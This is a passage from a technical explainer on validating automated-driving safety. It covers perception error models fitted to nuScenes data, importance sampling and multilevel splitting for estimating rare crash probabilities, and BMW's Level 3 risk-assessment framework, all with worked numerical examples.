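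The modeller chooses the **salient variables**, the scene features from which the model predicts errors. The 2023 model uses direction in sectors of 30 degrees, distance in steps of 10 metres, and four levels of visibility, which gives 480 combinations out to 100 metres. Sadeghi and colleagues also used speed, size and orientation, and traced rays from the sensor to calculate how much of each vehicle was hidden.

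**Fit the missed detections and their duration.** In each combination, a Markov chain switches an object between "detected" and "missed", with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Let a be the chance that a missed object is detected at the next step, and b the chance that a detected one is missed. Both come from counting:

a = (changes from missed to detected) / (all steps that start from missed),

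and likewise for b. In the long run,

detection rate = a / (a + b), and average gap = 1/a steps.

Suppose two detectors process ten frames a second and both find a car in 90% of frames. The first has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so its average gap is 1.1 frames. The second has a = 0.1 and b = 0.011, so its average gap is ten frames. The chance that a gap lasts a full second is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, for the first detector and 0.9⁹, or 39%, for the second.

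The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, which limits what the chain can represent. The one-second gap before the Philadelphia crash would cover only two or three labels, and a gap of a fifth of a second would usually fall between two of them. The simulator also has to use a half-second step, because running the chain ten times a second without refitting it would make every gap a fifth as long.

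To simulate position errors, the model draws two values for each detected object, the ratio of reported to true distance and the difference in direction. These follow a joint normal distribution with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. Together with a and b, that makes seven numbers to fit per combination, or 3,360 for all 480. Many combinations have few examples or none, so Piazzoni and colleagues pull each number towards the values in neighbouring zones, more strongly where data are scarce. A zone without any data receives the average of its neighbours. This is a reasonable estimate but not an upper confidence bound. It adds no margin for scarce data, unlike Salay and colleagues' bound, which was higher because data on crowded scenes were scarce.

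An error model should also be fitted to false detections. The 2023 model produces none, because it starts from real objects and can only remove or displace them. Sadeghi and colleagues also left them out, and this visibly affected their results. Their car completed 94% of its routes on average with the error model, but 82% with the real detector, which sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle. False detections are harder to model than misses because their causes often lie in the scenery, while the model takes only vehicles and pedestrians as input. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a neural network that takes in the whole scene, including a map, and returns a complete object list. The network can add false objects and make errors that neighbouring objects share.

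At each step, the simulator looks up each object's zone and visibility, randomly draws whether the object is detected given its previous state, and draws a position error if it is. The planner receives the list of detected objects and steers or brakes, and the simulator updates all positions before the next step. Because the draws are random, engineers repeat each encounter many times.

### When is the model good enough?

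The planner never receives an image, so the simulation does not have to look realistic. The condition for success, which Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) state in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, is that the model and the detector err equally often in the same situation:

P(model misses, given the salient variables of s) = P(detector misses, given s), for every situation s.

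A perception error model must match the detector's miss rate in each situation, not just overall. Its output depends only on the salient variables, so it can't be right about two situations that share those variables if one is harder for the detector. Gaps in detection must also last as long in the model as in reality.

Fully checking a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. Sadeghi and colleagues ran both their detector and their error model in a simulator, which allowed a more limited check. In one scenario, much like the Philadelphia crash, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and reveals a parked car. With the real detector, the car braked at full force after 13.5 seconds, and it did the same with the error model. With perfect perception, it never needed more than 9% of its braking force. A simpler model that added position noise but never missed anything produced almost the same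 trajectory as perfect perception, so it would have hidden the problem.

On a larger set of routes, the car hit other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the error model and 23 times with perfect perception. The timing matched less well, with a median of 41 seconds between collisions for the real detector and 63 seconds for the error model.

### Which errors caused collisions

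Before fitting models to data, the Piazzoni group built some by hand so that they could vary one kind of error at a time. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), they connected these models to Apollo's planner and ran each experiment at least 30 times. In the first scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light at 7, 10 or 15 metres per second. A Markov chain hid the vehicle ahead for periods averaging up to ten seconds.

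The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75%, after which further improvement made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short. A developer who raised the detection rate from 80% to 95% by removing only short gaps might therefore make the car no safer.

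Short interruptions were harmful in another experiment, in which a pedestrian crossed the road. The detector found the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracking software sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this approached 50% per frame, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it did not predict the crossing and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to a 2018 crash in which an experimental automated car killed a pedestrian. In the first scenario, the vehicle ahead was already in the car's path, so the planner did not need to predict that it would get there.

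In the 2023 study, Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the handmade models with three fitted ones, for a camera alone, a laser scanner alone, and a camera, laser scanner and radar together. They ran each model 500 times in each of three scenarios: a jaywalking pedestrian, a slow vehicle ahead, and both at once. They treated passing within a metre as equivalent to a collision. With the camera alone, this happened in 99.2% of runs with the pedestrian, 61.6% with the slow vehicle and 59.0% with both. With the other two setups it never happened.

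The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it failed because its position errors kept the planner from predicting the collision. Position noise had made little difference in a 2020 jaywalking test, but the group had itself chosen the size of that noise.

No failures in 500 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/500, or one in 167 encounters, which is the 95% upper bound by the rule of three. That bound applies only to the simulated car, and we can't use it to determine whether adding the camera and radar makes a car with a laser scanner safer.

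### A good average can hide a bad tail

Fitting methods choose the parameters that make the recorded data as a whole most probable, so thousands of ordinary frames outweigh a handful of unusual ones. The usual measures of fit have the same weakness. When Hanselmann and colleagues tested a learned planner, its planned path led to a collision in 3.20% of scenes with a real detector and 3.36% with the most probable output of their error model. When they searched for harmful errors within three standard deviations of the model's typical output, the collision rate rose to 6.20%. In a check with another detector, the harmful errors were no larger than the ones that detector really made. The search doesn't estimate how probable these harmful errors are, and two models could both match the 3.20% average yet differ greatly in how often they produce them.

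Assuming that errors are normally distributed is a common reason for a simulation to get the tail wrong. Suppose 99% of position errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, while the other 1%, perhaps from reflections, have one of 5 metres. The overall standard deviation is about 0.7 metres. Errors of more than 5 metres occur about once in 315 detections, but a normal distribution with the same overall standard deviation predicts about one in 700 billion.

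Sadeghi and colleagues found that their detector's speed errors had heavy tails, so in one of their simpler models they used Student's t-distribution, which makes large errors more likely. But when Hanselmann and colleagues tried both distributions with the same network and detector, Student's t fit the position errors better and the speed errors worse. Their measure of fit averages over many detections, so it can't show which distribution fits the rarest errors better.

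Label errors also affect the tail. Suppose annotators label 10,000 vehicles and overlook another 100, mostly dark or half-hidden ones. If the detector misses 5% of the labelled vehicles and 60% of the others, its true miss rate is 5.5% but its measured rate is 5%. The average hardly changes, but the 60 uncounted misses involve the vehicles the detector is most likely to lose for a long time. When the detector does find an unlabelled vehicle, the comparison with the labels counts it as a false detection. A label where there is no vehicle adds a miss that never happened. Coarse labels also lose detail. nuScenes puts every object that is less than 40% visible in one group, so a car that is almost completely hidden gets the same miss rate as one that is a third visible.

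### An omitted variable: low sun

The largest errors can come from a condition that nobody recorded. Suppose that a detector misses 2% of frames in ordinary light and 60% when the sun is low and straight ahead, which happens in 2% of encounters. Its average miss rate is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.16%.

Suppose also that ten misses in a row cause a crash, and that frames are independent once the light is known. Three error models, all with the correct average of 3.16%, then give very different answers:

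| Error model | Calculation | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Light omitted, frames independent | 0.0316¹⁰ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Light omitted, Markov chain | 0.0316 × 0.24⁹ | 1 in 12 million |
| Light included | 0.98 × 0.02¹⁰ + 0.02 × 0.6¹⁰ | 1 in 8,300 |

The 0.24 in the second row is the chance that one miss follows another when all the data are pooled. The Markov chain does much better than the first model because it accounts for the clustering of misses. But most clusters in the pooled data are short, and the chain uses 0.24 as a compromise for all of them. If the limit were one failure in 20 million demands, as in the earlier example, the detector would seem to need only a small improvement under this model, when its actual failure rate would be about 2,400 times the limit.

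The 2020 paper by Piazzoni and colleagues allowed for light and fog in the error model, but the fitted model of 2023 has no weather or lighting variable. Adding one requires labels for it and enough data in every combination. Five levels of light would increase the number of combinations from 480 to 2,400, and the same 5.6 hours of driving would have to cover them all.

Engineers could instead render the rare conditions and fit the error model to the result. *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a rendered simulation to inject faults such as extreme weather or a degraded camera, and records the errors at each stage, from the image to the detection to the distance estimate. In the paper's model, each error at one stage raises the error rate at the next, and this effect fades exponentially over time. Engineers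 can simulate as much bad weather as they need this way, but the resulting miss rates are only as accurate as the rendered rain and glare, and lighting is among the effects that engineers find hardest to reproduce.

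## How can simulation estimate failures too rare to observe?

With an error model, simulating an encounter takes little compute, but a good detector and planner may still fail only once in millions of encounters. The simplest way to estimate such a probability is to simulate encounters at random and count the failures. Other methods make failures more frequent in the simulator and then correct the estimate for the increase. They can reduce the number of runs many thousandfold, but they can also produce an estimate that is far too low, with no sign of the error in the output.

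### Counting failures in random runs

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws each encounter with the same probabilities as the model of real traffic. After N independent runs, the estimate of the failure probability p is the number of failures divided by N. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event, the useful measure is this error as a share of p:

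relative error = √(p(1 − p)/N) / p ≈ 1/√(Np).

Np is the expected number of failures, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how many failures the simulation produces. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and ten thousand give 1%. If p is one in a million, producing ten thousand failures takes ten billion runs, as Innes and Ramamoorthy calculate. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), about 800 million simulations of a simple intersection took three weeks and produced between 1,017 and 1,892 failures in each of four scenarios, enough for relative errors of 2% to 3%.

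Showing that p is below a limit takes fewer runs than measuring p. By the rule of three, 60 million runs without a failure support a 95% upper bound of one in 20 million, the limit in the earlier example. A system with p far below the limit will almost certainly pass this test, but one with p at half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing.

At the speeds Sadeghi and colleagues measured, 60 million runs of 100 frames each would take one laptop processor about 310 years with rendered laser scans or 17 years with an error model. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore treats special sampling methods as essential when the simulation runs the vehicle's actual software.

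### Making failures common, then correcting for it

In importance sampling, the computer draws runs from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more frequent. It then gives each run a weight,

w = (probability of the run in reality) / (probability of the run under the proposal),

and estimates the failure probability by adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by N.

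For example, take a detector that misses each frame independently with probability 0.1, and a car that crashes if the detector misses six frames in a row. The crash probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the simulator raises the miss probability to 0.8, then 0.8⁶, or 26%, of runs end in a crash, and each crash has a weight of (0.1/0.8)⁶ = 3.81 × 10⁻⁶. If 250 of 1,000 runs crash, the estimate is

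(250 / 1,000) × 3.81 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.95 × 10⁻⁶,

which is 5% too low. That is a typical error for this sampler with 1,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 355 million runs for the same accuracy.

The example is easy because there is only one way to crash, so every crash has the same weight. In general, the best proposal would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give p exactly. But constructing this proposal requires already knowing p, so practical methods try to approximate it.

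### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method builds a proposal in stages. The computer simulates a batch of encounters and ranks them by a measure of danger, such as the smallest gap between two cars. It keeps the most dangerous ones, typically between 1% and 20%, and adjusts the proposal to make encounters like these more likely. In mathematical terms, it chooses the proposal q that maximises

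Σ w × log q(run), summed over the runs it kept.

The next batch is more dangerous, so the threshold for keeping a run moves closer to a crash. Once it reaches a crash, the computer draws a final batch from the learned proposal and calculates the weighted estimate.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied this to complete driving programs, including one that steered from rendered camera images. The tested car shared two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California with five other vehicles, driven by networks that imitated human drivers. The method could change the vehicles' starting positions and speeds and 404 parameters of those networks. It learned to box in the tested car and to speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%.

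The learned proposals produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, a modest gain. For the rarest event in one test, 1.3 million runs of plain sampling gave a probability of 1.2 in 100,000. With 100,000 runs, the cross-entropy method gave 2.0 ± 0.9 in 100,000 and plain sampling gave 2.0 ± 1.4. Learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the final estimate.

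### The braking experiment

O'Kelly and colleagues made the traffic more dangerous without changing the detector's errors, whereas Innes and Ramamoorthy changed the detector's errors and kept the traffic the same. In their experiment, a car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the follower makes an emergency stop if its detector reports an obstacle within 10 metres. A run lasts 100 frames at 20 frames a second, and a gap of less than 2 metres counts as a crash. The only random element is whether the detector finds the car ahead in each frame.

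The detector is the image recognition network YOLO-V3, trained on labelled traffic photographs from the KITTI dataset. Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted an error model to its results on 37,498 obstacles. The model is a small neural network with 14 inputs describing the obstacle's type, position and rotation and how much of it is hidden. It outputs the probability of detection, and the simulator samples whether the obstacle is detected in each frame independently, given these inputs. The model predicted which obstacles the detector would miss only moderately well, scoring 0.777 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

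The proposal is another small network, whose only input is the distance between the cars. It was trained by the cross-entropy method in ten stages of 100 runs each. The runs' importance weights differed so much that a few runs would have dominated the learning, so Innes and Ramamoorthy raised each weight to the power 0.1 during training. The final estimate uses the original weights. For comparison, they tried a naive sampler that misses each frame with a probability of 50%.

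| Method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Naive sampler | 100 | 77 | 2.64 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.47 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Naive sampler | 1,000 | 748 | 4.75 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.16 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampler | 100 | 52 | 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.83 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The naive sampler's standard error understates its true error. Each estimate is an average over ten repetitions. With 100 runs, the naive sampler has a relative standard error of 18%, against 76% for the adaptive sampler, but its estimate is lower than the adaptive sampler's by a factor of about 10³³. When Innes and Ramamoorthy gave the naive sampler ten times as many runs, its estimate rose 18,000-fold, which would be practically impossible if 18% were its true error.

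The weights explain why the naive sampler fails. If the real detector misses 1% of frames, each miss that the naive sampler simulates multiplies the weight of the run by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each detection multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. A typical run with 50 misses and 50 detections has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. A run with only ten misses, all at the moment when braking would have helped, has a weight of about five billion, but the sampler would draw that exact run once in 10³⁰ attempts. The naive sampler therefore produces many crashes, but nearly all of them are of a kind that would practically never happen. The adaptive sampler learned to leave detection almost unchanged while the cars were far apart and to add misses only when they were close.

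The true value for this simulator is unknown, because checking the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to within 10% would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs of plain sampling. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that their sampler's crashes are about 10⁶⁹ times more probable under the error model than the naive sampler's. They also repeated the learning with two other measures of danger and got 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. The agreement is encouraging, but all three proposals depended on distance alone, so they could have missed the same crashes.

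### Precise and far too low

Mistaking a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ for 10⁻⁴⁸, or the reverse, doesn't matter when the limit is one in 20 million, because both are far below it. The same kind of error is dangerous when the true probability is above the limit and the estimate is below it, which can happen in a very simple case.

Suppose a detector's distance errors follow a normal distribution. The car hits the vehicle ahead if it overestimates the distance by 5 standard deviations or more. If it underestimates the distance by 4.5 or more, it brakes so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. The probabilities are 0.29 and 3.40 in a million, or 3.7 in a million together. Suppose also that the engineers know only about the first kind of crash and centre their importance-sampling proposal on an error of +5. Half of their runs crash, but they would draw an error of −4.5 or beyond only about once in 10²¹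 runs. After 10,000 runs, they estimate a crash probability of 0.29 in a million, with a relative standard error of about 2%. This estimate is 13 times too low, and it would lead them to conclude that the car meets a limit of one in a million when it actually exceeds it.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about examples of this kind. With any feasible number of runs, the estimate settles on the probability of the failures that the proposal covers, and the measured error very probably remains moderate. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions is correct, but almost every repetition gives too low a value and an extremely rare one gives a value far too high.

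The measured error is therefore a poor test of whether a sampler has run for long enough, as Choi and Glynn (2025) explain in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. They show that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the real distribution of failures differs from the proposal. If D is 10, about 22,000 runs are enough, but if D is 20, it takes about 485 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a simple example in which the real distribution is normal and the proposal is normal with half the variance. The true mean squared error is then infinite, but any actual set of runs would still produce a finite standard error.

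The problem also occurs in practice. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) compared methods on four simulated systems, using ten million plain runs to establish the true probabilities. One system was a pendulum that could fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average yet varied by only about 5% between trials, so repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. The paper's method, whose proposal responds to the system's state at each step, found both directions, and its estimates were 4% too low on average. In a test with a car and a pedestrian, where the methods could distort the pedestrian's perceived position and speed, the paper's method was 2% too low, compared with 22%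 for the cross-entropy method.

In a more extreme case from *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), a stripped-down version of the paper's sampler estimated a failure probability of 0.0000039 when the true value was about 0.0042. The estimate was about a thousand times too low, even though its variance was 46,000 times smaller than with plain sampling. On another problem, with a true probability of 4.8 in a million, the full sampler's estimate was within 1% of the true value.

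Engineers can reduce the danger by searching for different kinds of failure before choosing a proposal. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied two search methods to the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. Both methods found simulated collisions during merges and cut-ins where plain Monte Carlo found none. The researchers then used a statistical analysis to sort the collisions into common types. A proposal could include a component for each type. However, the search doesn't show how probable the collisions are or whether it has found every type.

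### Splitting a rare failure into near misses

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation in one of its forms, keeps the real distribution of errors and needs no weights. It reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare near misses. The first level might be a gap of less than 10 metres, the second a gap of less than 5 metres, and the last a collision. If F₁ to F_T are these events, each contained in the one before, then

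p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_T given F_(T−1)).

Five levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, give a failure probability p of one in 100,000. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that this calculation takes about 100,000 samples, 20,000 per level. Plain sampling would need ten million for a relative error of 10%.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied splitting to a car changing lanes on a highway. They replaced the car's laser-based detector with an error model fitted to 65,500 detection records from nuScenes. They simulated 250 lane changes and ranked them by how close the car came to breaking a traffic rule. In each round, they discarded the 25 safest runs and replaced each with a copy of a more dangerous run, up to the moment when that run first crossed that round's danger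 threshold. The simulator drew new perception errors from that point on, so the copy diverged from the original. Each round multiplies the estimate by 225/250, or 0.9, and about 59 rounds reduce it to 0.002.

They used rules that the car broke often enough for 100,000 plain runs to provide a reference value:

| Rule | Reference | 250 plain runs | Cross-entropy method | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
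| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 7.6 × 10⁻²² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 0 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The cross-entropy sampler in this table came from Innes and Ramamoorthy's own braking study, and its estimate for unnecessary braking was too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. As it learned the rule about holding up traffic, it produced more violations at each stage, but its estimate fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that the sampler was concentrating on a small set of improbable failures. A high share of crashes, like the 52 in 100 runs of the braking experiment, is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right.

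Splitting's estimates were within about a third of the reference values for the first three rules, but the margins were wide. For unnecessary braking, the reported margin of ± 2.1 × 10⁻³ was larger than the estimate. For the rarest rule, the estimate was seven times too high, although the reference value is based on only about five violations. All four reference values are more than 900 times as large as a limit of one in 20 million, so the test provides little evidence about how splitting performs at that level.

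Splitting works badly when the measure of danger gives no early warning. A car that is about to fail to detect a pedestrian may look safe until the last second, and ranking runs by how dangerous they look will then not help find the failure. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) names two further difficulties: generating new samples within each level, and spacing the levels so that the steps are neither too small nor too large. In the lane-change study, discarding too few or too many runs per round sometimes left only runs with identical scores, so the procedure could not continue.

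Copying also preserves any conditions the original runs shared. If low sun affects one encounter in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that none of 250 starting runs includes it, and a method that redraws only the perception errors cannot add it later. In a two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, where a good proposal had to cover failures around two different points, splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

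Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, already used subset simulation and similar techniques. They said the main obstacle was scenarios with many variables.

### From an estimate to an upper bound

If a sampler may have missed a whole kind of failure, adding two standard errors to its estimate does not give an upper bound. Arief and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a larger region that is certain to contain the true failure region, which they do not know exactly.

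The certainty comes from assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a combination of inputs causes a failure, any combination at least as extreme in every input also causes one. Suppose the inputs are a distance error and a detection delay, and a simulated car stops safely with an error of 3 metres and a delay of 0.4 seconds. Under this assumption, it would also stop safely with any smaller error and shorter delay, so this one run shows that a whole rectangle of cases is safe. Many safe runs give overlapping rectangles, and the method treats every case outside them as a failure.

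The boundary of this region has a great many corners, which makes sampling slow. Arief and colleagues train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary and then shift it until the area it calls safe lies entirely within the cleared rectangles. An optimisation program finds the most probable points of the enlarged failure region, and the proposal places a normal distribution at each of them. The resulting estimate satisfies

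P(estimate < (1 − ε) × p) ≤ δ.

With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, dividing the estimate by 0.9 gives a 95% upper bound. If the network is poor, the bound is too high but still valid.

In the two-dimensional test, the true probability was as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴, and the upper bounds always stayed above it. A simple cross-entropy sampler gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its reported relative error was usually below 5%. Arief and colleagues then simulated a car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the human driver's acceleration. Their method took about 400 seconds of computing to check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo.

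The guarantee requires monotonicity and normally distributed inputs, and Arief and colleagues describe the car-following example as only close to monotonic. Perception errors can break monotonicity, since braking for an imaginary obstacle sometimes prevents a real collision. In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) later used a neural network to build a proposal distribution for testing a traffic sign classifier. Their method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%. Its estimate was much less conservative than the certified bound but lacked the guarantee.

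Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a bound without assuming anything about the shape of the failure region. They draw a share α of the runs from a proposal aimed at failures and the rest from the real distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), so a missed kind of failure cannot hide behind an enormous weight. With probability at least 1 − β,

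p ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the weighted estimate and V is the measured variance of the weighted results.

In one test, a simulated quadrotor broke its height limits in about 1.37% of flights. A million runs gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. For very rare failures, however, the bound's last term removes this advantage. With β = 0.05 and half the runs from each distribution, that term is about 17/N, even if no run fails. When plain sampling produces no failures, the rule of three gives a bound of 3/N. To support a limit of one in 20 million, this method therefore needs at least 340 million runs, while plain sampling needs 60 million.

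The mixture must also apply to whole runs. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that limiting the weight in each frame does not usefully limit the product of those weights over a run. With a maximum of 2 per frame, a run of 100 frames could still have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰.

A safety assessment needs protection against an estimate far below the true failure probability, but some results with "upper" in their name limit overestimation instead. For example, Wang and colleagues prove an upper envelope for their splitting method, which makes it unlikely that the estimate is far above the true probability.

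### What a simulation's confidence interval covers

A 95% confidence interval for a simulated failure probability accounts for sampling noise, the variation between runs of the same simulation with different random numbers. If the error formula is valid, 95% of such intervals would contain the simulator's failure probability, but they may not contain the failure probability on the road.

The earlier low-sun example shows how much the two can differ. A Markov chain that left out the light gave one crash in 12 million encounters, but the detector's actual rate was one in 8,300. A plain simulation of 1.2 billion encounters with that chain would produce about 100 crashes and a 95% interval from about one in 15 million to one in 10 million. Running a hundred times as many encounters would narrow the interval to about 2% on either side of the same wrong value.

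Innes and Ramamoorthy's estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ depends heavily on their stated assumption that the error model is well calibrated. If, in one encounter in a million, something outside the model's 14 inputs blinds the detector until the car crashes, the crash probability is at least 200 million times the estimate. O'Kelly and colleagues likewise warn that their probabilities are meaningful only if the assumed traffic is realistic. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates without evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes.

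Small errors in the model can also cause large errors in the estimated rate of rare failures. If a crash takes ten independent misses in a row, a detector that misses 3% of frames crashes 58 times as often as one that misses 2%. When miss rates are uncertain because data are scarce, engineers can account for this by setting every rate to its upper confidence limit before they simulate, as Salay and colleagues did in their crash calculation. If all those limits hold together with 95% confidence, and the simulation adds a 95% bound of its own, the result holds with at least 90% confidence, provided that extra misses never make the simulated car safer. The result covers only the conditions that the model distinguishes, so this method would not correct for the omitted low sun.

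## What does a complete risk calculation for a released car look like?

In March 2025, Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors published *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes how the company assessed the risk of its first Level 3 system. At Level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when asked. The calculation starts with how often a dangerous situation occurs in traffic and ends with injuries per hour. Werling and colleagues warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic for clarity, particularly in the numbers, so the figures below illustrate the method but don't measure the BMW's safety.

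The system, Personal Pilot L3, drove in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced it as an option for customers in Germany. BMW no longer sells it, and the company's own overview says it was offered from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. The option cost €5,110 and did not work in construction zones, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. BMW said demand was too low to make it profitable, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026). The company was still developing Level 3 systems in November 2026, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

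### From a limit for the car to a limit for one situation

BMW's safety objective is a positive risk balance, which means that the system must cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions. In the example, accident statistics show 140 severe and 10 fatal injuries in a billion hours of manual driving. The limit for severe or fatal injuries is therefore

150 / 10⁹ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

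or one in 6.7 million hours. The framework also calls for a safety factor that would make this limit stricter, but the example leaves it out.

The engineers then list the situations in which wrong behaviour could hurt someone. They can accept some of these risks. A tree would fall into the gap ahead of the car about six times in a billion hours, and if one in ten of these falls injures someone severely, the risk from falling trees accounts for 0.4% of the limit even if the car never reacts. Other risks lead the engineers to change the product, as in one example where the team gives up automatic lane changes because the planned sensors could not be reliable enough. In the remaining situations, the car must be able to avoid the collision.

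One of these is a partially blocked lane. The vehicle ahead steers around a car or truck that has stopped between two lanes, and the automated car will hit it unless it brakes. The injury rate is a product of four factors:

injury rate = encounters per hour × P(no reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury).

Fleet data give one encounter every 50 hours, or 0.02 per hour. Without a reaction a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. If this situation may cause one death in a billion hours, the car may fail to react in at most

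10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of encounters, or one in two million. By the rule of three, showing this directly at 95% confidence would take six million encounters without a failure, or 300 million hours of driving.

### Measuring the traffic and the sensors

The traffic data come from recordings made by customers' cars. They include the speed of the customer's car, how far the stopped vehicle intrudes into the lane, its angle, and its sideways offset, which determines how much of it is visible. The stopped vehicle is a car in 72% of cases and a truck in 28%. The engineers fit a distribution to each variable and join the distributions with a Gaussian copula, a formula that links them through a table of correlations. For example, intrusion and offset have a correlation of 0.24. Under this type of copula, extreme values coincide less and less often the more extreme they are, so it may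 understate how often rare combinations occur.

Customers' cars have older sensors, so their recordings cannot show how well the new ones work. The engineers measure that on a test track, after screening experiments to find out which conditions matter. In the example, a team varies offset, angle, speed and rain one at a time in 100 runs and concludes that the angle probably has no effect. It then tries all 16 combinations in 96 runs and finds that the angle matters after all. Werling and colleagues generated these data from a formula:

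response = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise,

where x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, each −1 at its low setting and +1 at its high one. At low speed, the two terms containing the angle cancel exactly. A team that varies the angle only at low speed will find no effect however often it repeats the test.

The team then re-creates the blocked lane 1,000 times, with conditions drawn from the fitted traffic distribution. Three sensor channels, based on radar, camera and lidar (a laser scanner), fail to detect the vehicle 0, 1 and 2 times. The framework converts these counts with a Bayesian formula:

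estimated failure probability = (failures + 1) / (runs + 2).

The formula treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing, updates this with the test results, and takes the average. It gives 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% (the paper misprints them as ten times smaller). Even a channel that never failed therefore gets a failure probability above zero. But under the formula's own assumptions, the true failure probability of the channel with no failures has a 37% chance of being higher than the estimate, and its 95% upper bound is three times the estimate.

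In the other runs, each channel detects the vehicle at some distance, which the engineers fit by regression:

log(distance) = β₀ + β₁ × offset + β₂ × |angle| + β₃ × speed + noise.

For the sensor in the example, these conditions explain 48% of the variation, and the simulation draws the rest as normally distributed noise. The engineers use the distance itself instead of a pass/fail threshold, because braking late can still prevent a collision or make it less severe. A thousand runs can confirm the shape of the noise only for deviations that occur more often than about once in a thousand runs.

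### Following one encounter through the network

A Bayesian network joins these pieces by multiplying the distributions of all variables, each given its "parents", the variables with arrows pointing to it:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π f(xᵢ given the parents of xᵢ).

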